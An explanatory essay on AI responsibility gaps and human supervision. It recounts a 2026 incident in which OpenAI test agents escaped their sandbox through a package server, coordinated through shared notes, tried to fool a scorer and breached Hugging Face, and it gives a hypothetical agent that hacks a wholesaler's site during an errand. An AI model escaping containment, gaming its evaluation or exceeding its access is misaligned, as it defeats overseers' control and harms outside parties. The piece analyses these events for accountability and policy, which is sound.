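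They also think people have been arguing about four different gaps under one name. Matthias and Sparrow worry about the *culpability gap*, in which nobody deserves blame. A *moral accountability gap* exists when people cannot explain their own decisions, as when a doctor cannot tell her patient why the software reached its diagnosis. Citizens face a *public accountability gap* when a public official cannot explain a decision, for instance because a private contractor keeps the workings of a welfare system secret. An *active responsibility gap* exists when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent future harm, or cannot carry it out.

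The distinction helps because closing one gap can leave another open. An army that names a responsible officer for each weapon has somebody to put on trial, but the officer may be unable to explain why the weapon fired. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore recommend designing machines and the organisations around them for *meaningful human control*, which is control strong enough that a system's actions follow human reasons and can be traced to a person who understood them.

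### Blaming the nearest person

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame somebody who had little power to prevent the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone gives way in a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can likewise absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the machine and the company that built it. Sparrow had a similar worry about the officer who would be punished for a weapon's choice.

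On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. Some months earlier, it had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

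Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a crumple zone. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and the investigators thought that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. If she looked up too late to brake, her responsibility traces back to her choice to look away when her job was to watch the road. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing causes.

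Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years of probation. It was fair to give her some of the blame, but much less fair that she alone was prosecuted, when Uber had chosen to rely on one person to catch whatever its software missed, a dull job that people tend to do badly.

### Three break-ins

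Suppose three people use the same AI agent, and each time it breaks into a wholesaler's computer system. A thief orders it to break in and copy the customers' card numbers. An office manager asks it to sort out unpaid invoices. To save time, she gives it her administrator password and switches off its approval prompts, despite the product's warning that the agent may use any access it finds. A café owner keeps the ordinary settings and asks only for the cheapest coffee beans, and the agent exploits a flaw in the wholesaler's website to read its private price list.

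The thief may not know how the agent gets in, and might not understand the method if somebody explained it. He can still be blamed, even though the agent is a far better hacker than he is, because he knows he is stealing card numbers and chose a victim he could have left alone. If the agent also deletes the wholesaler's backups to hide its tracks, which he never asked it to do, tracing makes him responsible for that too, because anyone who sends an agent to break into a system can expect it to do some damage.

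The office manager is in a meeting during the break-in, so she does not know about it and cannot stop it. Her responsibility traces back to the morning, when she ignored the warning and removed the approval prompts. She is to blame for taking that risk, though less than the thief, since she did not want anyone harmed.

How much blame she deserves depends on how clearly she was warned and how often the agent interrupted her, details that people often leave out. A clear warning on the screen where she typed the password counts heavily against her, but a sentence on page 40 of the terms of service hardly counts. If the agent asked for approval every ten seconds, mostly for harmless steps, switching the prompts off was less unreasonable, and the developer deserves some blame for a safeguard so disruptive that people disable it.

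The café owner also fails both conditions, and the only earlier choice to which blame could be traced is her decision to use a widely sold product for its advertised purpose. She is no more to blame than a passenger in the lift. This would change if she read the agent's log, saw how it had obtained the price list, and used the list anyway.

Whether the user can fairly be blamed might also change as incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 become common knowledge. But a vague awareness that agents sometimes misbehave, like knowing that cars sometimes have faulty brakes, does not tell her what to do differently. The developer is in a better position to know. If its tests had shown agents breaking into websites to finish ordinary errands, the developer is to blame for releasing the product. If it tested thoroughly and found nothing like this, there may be a real responsibility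 gap, though someone still has to cover the wholesaler's loss.

### How people assign blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied what the public thinks about cases like these. In five online studies, British and American participants read about Henry Brown, a user whose AI system hacked hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank. Each participant read one version of the story, and about 50 to 80 people read each version. Participants rated every party from 0 to 100 for how much it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without that party. The average blame ratings were as follows.

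| What participants read | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | not mentioned |
| Henry asks for quick money, and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | not mentioned |
| Henry asks for nothing, and the AI hacks for its own ends | 49 | 73 | not mentioned |
| Henry orders the hack, and the developer had released the AI knowing it could attack banks | 88 | 49 | 78 |
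| Henry asks for quick money and goes shopping, and the developer had not tested the AI properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants blamed Henry most when he ordered the hack, and blamed the AI more than him when it chose the method. Ratings for causing the losses mostly followed the same pattern. Participants also judged people more harshly than machines for the same decision. When the AI told Henry to make money quickly and he decided to hack the bank, his average blame rating was 94. When Henry gave that instruction and the AI decided to hack the bank, the AI's average was 74.

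Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions that mentioned one. When Henry had ordered the hack, mentioning the developer did not reduce Henry's blame, so participants were not dividing up a fixed amount of blame.

Whether there is a responsibility gap depends on whether anybody deserves the blame. Carro and Lagnado's studies measured whether people assign blame, which doesn't support their claim that the results run counter to the gap. Participants kept holding people responsible even when the AI acted with a lot of autonomy, but we would also expect people to always find someone to blame if moral crumple zones are common.

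Some of the ratings are also hard to defend as judgements of how much blame Henry deserved. In the version where he asked for nothing, he only told the AI that he wanted money for a political campaign, and he did not know what it would do. Participants still blamed him as much as when he had asked for the money. His blame rating fell from 50 to 28 when the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, although his request was the same. It also fell, from 50 to 36, when the story added a careless developer, even though in that version Henry was also at fault for leaving the AI unsupervised against the developer's instructions.

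These comparisons are between separate groups that read slightly different stories, and the drop to 36 was barely statistically significant. The paper's group sizes for its second study also do not add up. Even so, the drop to 28 is large, and how the story describes the machine should not affect what its user deserves.

Carro and Lagnado present their work as description rather than as a theory of what is right, but the ratings still have a practical use. They note that courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. A lawyer defending a developer should therefore expect jurors to think as these participants did. But the participants read exactly what Henry had asked for and what the developer had or had not tested. In a real case, the two sides usually dispute what each party knew and could have stopped.

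## A harm that no one ordered: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of the agents' attempts to pass a test, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The incident is unusually well documented because OpenAI has published a long account of what its staff saw beforehand and what they did about it.

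### Two months of warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent must exploit a specific flaw in a program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that stop its products from doing dangerous cyber work. It relied instead on a sandbox, a test environment without access to the internet or to the rest of the company's systems. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared server that stored packages.

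Turning off the filters was reasonable in itself, just as a carmaker has to crash cars to learn how safe they are. But it left the sandbox as the main protection for everyone outside, and agents had been finding ways around OpenAI's controls since May. OpenAI gives this sequence of events in its technical report.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed | Nothing reported |
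| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving one another notes on the server | Nothing reported |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in the server | At about this time, a team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym made themselves administrators of the server and scanned the research network | On-call staff traced an alert to the test but advised that it need not stop |
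| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy traffic brought the server down | Staff discovered the takeover and switched the server off |
| 5–7 July | Nothing reported | Staff blocked the routes they knew about, warned the maker of the server's software, and resumed testing |

The first of these agents were not taking a hacking test. The agent on 8 May had to complete a spreadsheet but could not open the files it needed. Four days later, another agent could not get a file of protein data, so it left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Agents with ordinary tasks were therefore already probing a server for weaknesses, which is a concern for people like the café owner who only wants cheap coffee beans.

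The repairs in July closed particular routes but did not change the agents' tendency to look for new ones. OpenAI says the leaders who handled security incidents had not grasped how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI had also trained one of the models in the test during the weeks when agents could reach both the notes and the internet, so that model may have learned to look for them.

### The attack

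Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers in a version with more safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

When testing resumed, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. By the evening of 8 July, some had found a new way to leave messages on the package server. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs much of what followed. The three researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging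 Face. One agent coordinated much of the work, sending out hundreds of assignments.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit did not let anyone in. ExploitGym's makers had not intended this. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the right flags without doing the tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it, which led to the attack.

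Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the researchers know, the scorer did not check how agents had obtained their flags, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

Wijk and colleagues describe agents that joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, which seems to conflict with Fortune's report that the AI did not know it was hacking. This doesn't make the agents fit to be punished, for the reasons Sparrow gave, but it suggests that clearer instructions alone might not have prevented the attack. The researchers' figures are estimates, because they had over a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that they call "often-unreliable".

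The agents left the sandbox through a flaw in the package server's software that was unknown to its maker, JFrog. They found Hugging Face users' login credentials that were already public on the internet, and combined them with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on its production servers, took some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used someone's account at another company to store material for the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) gives an early count of more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions, far more than a person could have checked as they happened.

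### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face itself caught and contained the attack. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data.

OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July because agents were attacking its internal systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped the test and announced its role on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

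OpenAI and the outside researchers each published a report on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the outside review to the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a longer period, starting on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove confidential details from their report.

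They did not investigate the May warnings or how well OpenAI responded, so most of the public evidence about what OpenAI knew comes from OpenAI itself. The company had a motive to look careful, which makes the embarrassing parts of its account easier to believe.

### One company in every role

We can learn from the intrusion whether anyone has to answer for a harm that nobody ordered. We can't learn how to divide blame between a developer and a customer, because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user.

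JFrog and Hugging Face also played a part through flaws in their software and systems, as did some Hugging Face users who had let their credentials become public. But leaving a system vulnerable does not make someone responsible for a break-in, and none of them decided to run the test.

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test at any moment during the attack, but they did not know the attack was happening. As with the drunk driver, any blame must be for an earlier choice, and the best candidate is the decision to resume testing on 7 July.

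OpenAI controlled that decision. It could have waited, run fewer agents, removed the package server, or watched the agents more closely. It removed the server after the attack. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

OpenAI also argues in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, OpenAI had a way to detect the attack and did not use it where its agents were most dangerous. The test's purpose justified letting agents attack their targets inside the sandbox, but not monitoring them so poorly.

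### What OpenAI could have foreseen

The knowledge condition is harder to settle. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

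By 7 July, OpenAI's staff knew that agents taking this test had taken control of the package server. Some of them also knew that agents had reached the internet in May. As far as OpenAI reports, nobody had seen agents attack another company. But a person can be to blame for a harm without foreseeing its details, like a boy who drops bricks from a bridge without knowing whom they will hit. Anyone who knew that hacking agents had already got past their controls could expect that the next escape might hurt someone outside the company.

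In OpenAI's defence, it had blocked the routes it knew about, and the agents got out through a different flaw. One of the outside investigators was also surprised, as the title of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* shows. Still, someone could be surprised that 700 agents organised a joint attack and yet have expected some kind of escape. The agents had already used a previously unknown flaw in June, so OpenAI had good reason to think they could find another.

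Two incidents in May had also involved Hugging Face. Agents used login tokens that the site's users had exposed, first to search for a missing file and later to set up a page on the site that could relay internet traffic. OpenAI has found no evidence linking the second incident to the July attack, and its chronology does not record anyone noticing either incident at the time.

"Entirely foreseeable" therefore seems too strong if it covers the scale of the attack and the choice of victim. But another escape and the risk to outsiders were foreseeable, which is enough to make the decision to resume testing look careless. If the agents had escaped for the first time in July, through a flaw that nobody knew about, there might have been a real responsibility gap. In that case, only a rule like the strict liability that the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes could have made OpenAI pay.

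It is much less clear who at OpenAI deserves the blame. One team saw the notes in May, on-call staff let the test continue in June, and others may have approved the restart in July. This is the problem of many hands, and perhaps no single employee knew enough to deserve much blame. The person on call in June could easily become a moral crumple zone. But we can expect a company to pass warnings to its decision-makers, so OpenAI's ignorance resembles the kind that Aristotle did not excuse.

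Pusateri is right that other companies have had similar trouble, though the examples here don't cover every major laboratory. KPBS reports that Anthropic and Meta have both found that their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. In October, Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

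Escapes at several companies don't show that OpenAI was careful, because they give people who run such tests more reason to expect an escape. OpenAI could not have learned from Anthropic's disclosure, which came after the attack on Hugging Face, but it had its own incidents to learn from. By September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside test environments. Any laboratory that has run similar tests since then, with similar safeguards, has knowingly risked an escape.

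### The lawsuits

Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action, and Nvidia has since agreed to buy the company. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first suit over the intrusion on 29 September, suing OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing access to them, without permission. Knowledge could be hard to prove, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the intrusion while it was happening. LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. In its complaint, LASST writes that OpenAI "is both the developer and deployer" of the AI, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

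LASST also has to explain why it can sue over an attack on somebody else. It claims it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. This injury is rather indirect, and OpenAI may well challenge it. LASST wants a court order that bars OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and makes the company change how it develops AI.

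Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, thinks the same law covers incidents at other AI companies, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Reports up to early October mention no ruling.

California sued in the same court on 16 November. It alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by assuring the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. Bonta rejected shifting the blame onto machines, according to *Калифорния съди OpenAI*, a Bulgarian report on his press conference. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits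 from risky practices. The state is also seeking damages, according to KPBS.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company has disclosed publicly. The number is hard to interpret because "losing control" could include both an agent fetching a forbidden file and one breaking into a company. It would matter most if many of the incidents happened before 7 July and OpenAI knew about them at the time.

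California says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. Days after the suit was filed, The Vanguard USA noted that no court had tested the allegations.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the intrusion. The suit is mainly about the dangers the state says ChatGPT poses to users, especially children. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge there sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

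On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, he argues that the state needs to show only that it is substantially likely to win, without separately proving irreparable harm. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded that it had already paused training of its most capable models. The judge had not ruled by the end of September, and no later ruling has been reported.

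Uthmeier cites the Hugging Face attack in support of his request, but it fits Florida's case less well than the other two. It is good evidence for outside supervision of how OpenAI develops and tests its models, but it has much less to do with whether children should use ChatGPT, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI and no customer had started them.

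## Whether people can supervise tools that outperform them

OpenAI's staff could have stopped their agents at any point during the attack on Hugging Face, but they did not know there was anything to stop. A supervisor has to notice what the machine is doing, recognise when it is going wrong, and step in before it does damage. A driving instructor can do this because she drives better than her pupil. If the pupil were the better driver, the instructor would sometimes grab the wheel during a safe manoeuvre or fail to intervene in a dangerous one.

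Supervisors don't always need to be better at the job than the tool they supervise. A diner who can't cook can tell when the soup is too salty, and a homeowner who can't fix a roof can see whether it still leaks. Whether people can supervise tools that outperform them depends largely on the task, and also on what the supervision is meant to achieve.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" in the 2010s, mostly without defining it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They extended Fischer and Ravizza's account of how a person controls her own actions to machines, and arrived at two conditions for such control.

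They call the first condition *tracking*. The system's behaviour must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy tanks, and one of the tanks is parked beside a school bus. He has a strong reason to spare that tank. A drone that attacks it anyway fails to track his reasons, even if he is watching on a screen.

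*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others can fairly hold her responsible for those effects. This resembles how we blame a drunk driver for his earlier drinking, since in both cases we look for a person who knew enough at the right time.

Neither condition requires a person to watch the machine while it works. An airbag inflates in a few hundredths of a second without the driver's approval, but it does what the driver would want, and engineers understand it well. A person can also approve everything a machine does and still lack meaningful control. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with intelligence officers, that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a program called Lavender, mainly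 to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army disputed the report and said that analysts examine targets independently. If +972 was right, a person approved every strike, but that approval hardly met either condition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not settle how closely a system must follow human reasons, or how much somebody has to understand. The second question gets harder as tools improve. The developer of an AI agent may know from tests how often it goes wrong without being able to tell when, and it isn't obvious whether that is enough understanding for tracing. It seems enough for an agent that books train tickets but much too little for a weapon.

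### The rules for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. According to the definitions quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once activated, and it still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it.

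The Arms Control Association complained that the department again failed to explain what "appropriate levels" means when it revised the directive in 2023. The vagueness is probably deliberate, since CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, points out that the phrase has been central to the American position in international talks. The phrase lets the department argue, reasonably, that the right amount of human judgment differs between difficult decisions in a city and a missile attack at sea. But it also makes it difficult to show that any particular weapon breaks the rule.

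Other parts of the directive are more definite. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further instructions from the operator. Operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls and switch its functions on and off. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them.

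One exemption from the senior approvals covers weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment, such as incoming missiles. Operators have the least time to think in these situations. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to trust the system, and they fired, killing both men on board the aircraft.

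The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber weapons, so it does not cover an army's agent that breaks into computer networks, however independently the agent acts.

American policy may be moving further from human approval. Bloomberg reviewed an unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and anticipates systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". It also states that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This can be true alongside the doctrine's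 statements about future systems. A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

### The weapons talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) drafted possible rules in its *Rolling text* (2025). The experts wrote "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and avoided the phrase "meaningful human control". Under the draft, states should make sure that the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, by limiting its types of target, area, operating time and number of attacks. They should also make sure that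 people can deactivate the weapon in time and that it cannot significantly change its own mission through learning. The experts add that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

Most of these limits work without a person watching. A drone that can attack only radar stations, within ten square kilometres, for one hour, can do limited harm even if nobody can follow its decisions. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked delegates whether people could exercise control indirectly like this, before the weapon selects a target. For a weapon that reacts faster than its operator, this may be the only meaningful control. But a limit on area helps little if there are farmers in the area and the weapon cannot distinguish them from soldiers.

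The requirement of understanding weakened during the negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the experts had deleted a demand that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for it. That demand was close to the tracing condition. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) also called users' functional understanding a key part of meaningful human control, and welcomed the draft's provisions on training and readable controls.

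A November 2024 draft prohibited weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By January 2026, Human Rights Watch was asking the experts to include an explicit ban of this kind, because the text only required states to ensure control and did not clearly forbid weapons that lack it. The difference matters if a state tries to ensure control, fails, and wants to use the weapon anyway.

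The experts finished in September, and their final report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. However, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text, which no longer mentions predictability, explainability, or the design and development of weapons. Leaving out design is a serious loss if the operator has only seconds to act, because designers then make most of the important decisions.

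At their Review Conference, early on 21 November, the treaty's members agreed to spend two more years preparing an international instrument. They decide by consensus, so any single government can block an agreement. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the experts may develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but that the conference gave them no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Some newspapers slightly overstated the decision by calling it the opening of formal negotiations. A month before the decision, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations on an instrument.

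The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of consensus to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports its argument that these weapons can be unpredictable in a way that a bullet is not. In a statement quoted in ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), the ICRC added that AI systems had shown during 2026 that they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. The second point is stronger because armies already use weapons with somewhat unpredictable effects, such as artillery, but a shell cannot work around the limits its crew has set.

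### What European law asks of a supervisor

The European Union's AI Act does not cover military systems, but Article 14 sets similar requirements for "high-risk" civilian ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. Once these requirements take effect, developers will have to build such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it. She must also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

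This describes supervision better than "appropriate levels of human judgment" does. But it is much easier for a developer to provide a stop button and a clear screen than to provide a person who uses them well. Psychologists have studied for decades whether people can.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, but they still rely on people to watch the machine in case it fails and to do whatever the designers could not automate, which tends to be the hardest part.

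People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research from around the Second World War finding that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An operator who seldom runs the plant by hand also gets worse at running it, so when the alarm goes off, an out-of-practice person has to take over a plant already in trouble. Bainbridge noted that the best automatic systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

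Some recent evidence for this loss of skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before they started using it. The study was observational, so different patients or heavier workloads might explain part of the drop.

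Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes decisions faster or from more information than a person can handle, the person cannot check in real time that each one is correct. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is strange to rely on human judgment to decide when the computer is wrong. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. That is a bit too strong, since people can still judge results they can see, but it fits an operator who has to approve each decision before its results are visible.

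### Automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that warned them about problems. The computer was usually right, and the students could check everything on other instruments, which they knew were completely reliable. When the computer missed a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, while students without it responded correctly to the same events 97% of the time. When the computer gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about two thirds of the time.

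Students in a simulator may be less careful than professionals in a real cockpit, but experience only partly protects against this kind of error. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI. The most experienced group, who could read mammograms well without help, gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%.

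A follow-up experiment casts doubt on two of Article 14's remedies. Skitka and her colleagues reported in 2000 that pairs of people were just as likely as individuals to miss problems the computer had missed and to follow its bad advice. Teaching participants about automation bias made them follow bad advice less often, but did not help them notice problems the computer had missed. The pairs worked together, whereas the AI Act requires two separate confirmations. Separate confirmations may work better if neither person knows what the other has decided, although both will already have seen the machine's answer.

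### Teams of people and AI

A person who checks an AI's advice might still improve the result, even if it sometimes misleads her. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT, covers 106 experiments, with 370 estimates of how people, AI systems, and the two together performed the same task.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* of −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Working together improved on people's own performance when people were better than the AI (*g* of 0.46), but fell short of the AI's own performance when the AI was better (*g* of −0.54).

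Two of the experiments show how this happens. In one, people classified photographs of birds correctly 81% of the time, an AI did so 73% of the time, and the two together were right 90% of the time. The people knew enough about birds to tell when to ignore the AI. In the other, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The AI was right 73% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. People who cannot tell a fake review from a real one presumably cannot tell when the AI is wrong either.

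Teams lost most clearly on decisions, such as diagnosing a patient or picking out a fake. They did better when creating something, such as a text, but only about a tenth of the estimates came from such tasks, and the average gain could have been due to chance. Providing the AI's explanations or confidence levels made no reliable difference.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so very few used anything like today's agents. They also mostly measured average accuracy, and a supervisor may be worth having even if she lowers it. Suppose an AI approves loans slightly better than a bank clerk does, but once a year tries to lend a customer a thousand times what he asked for. A clerk who occasionally overrules good decisions but always catches the absurd loan could save the bank a lot of money. The meta-analysis is evidence against relying on people to catch subtle mistakes, but it is much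 weaker evidence about obvious ones.

Later studies with language models fit the same pattern. In a trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model evidently ignored a lot of good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. In a smaller trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues (2025), doctors who saw a model's advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73%, while those who saw advice without errors scored about 85%, even though all of them had been trained to use AI.

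Doctors can trust a model too little in one study and too much in another. Telling them to be more sceptical would help in the second case but make the first worse. They need a way to tell which answers are wrong, and finding one gets harder as the model improves.

### Approving what an agent does

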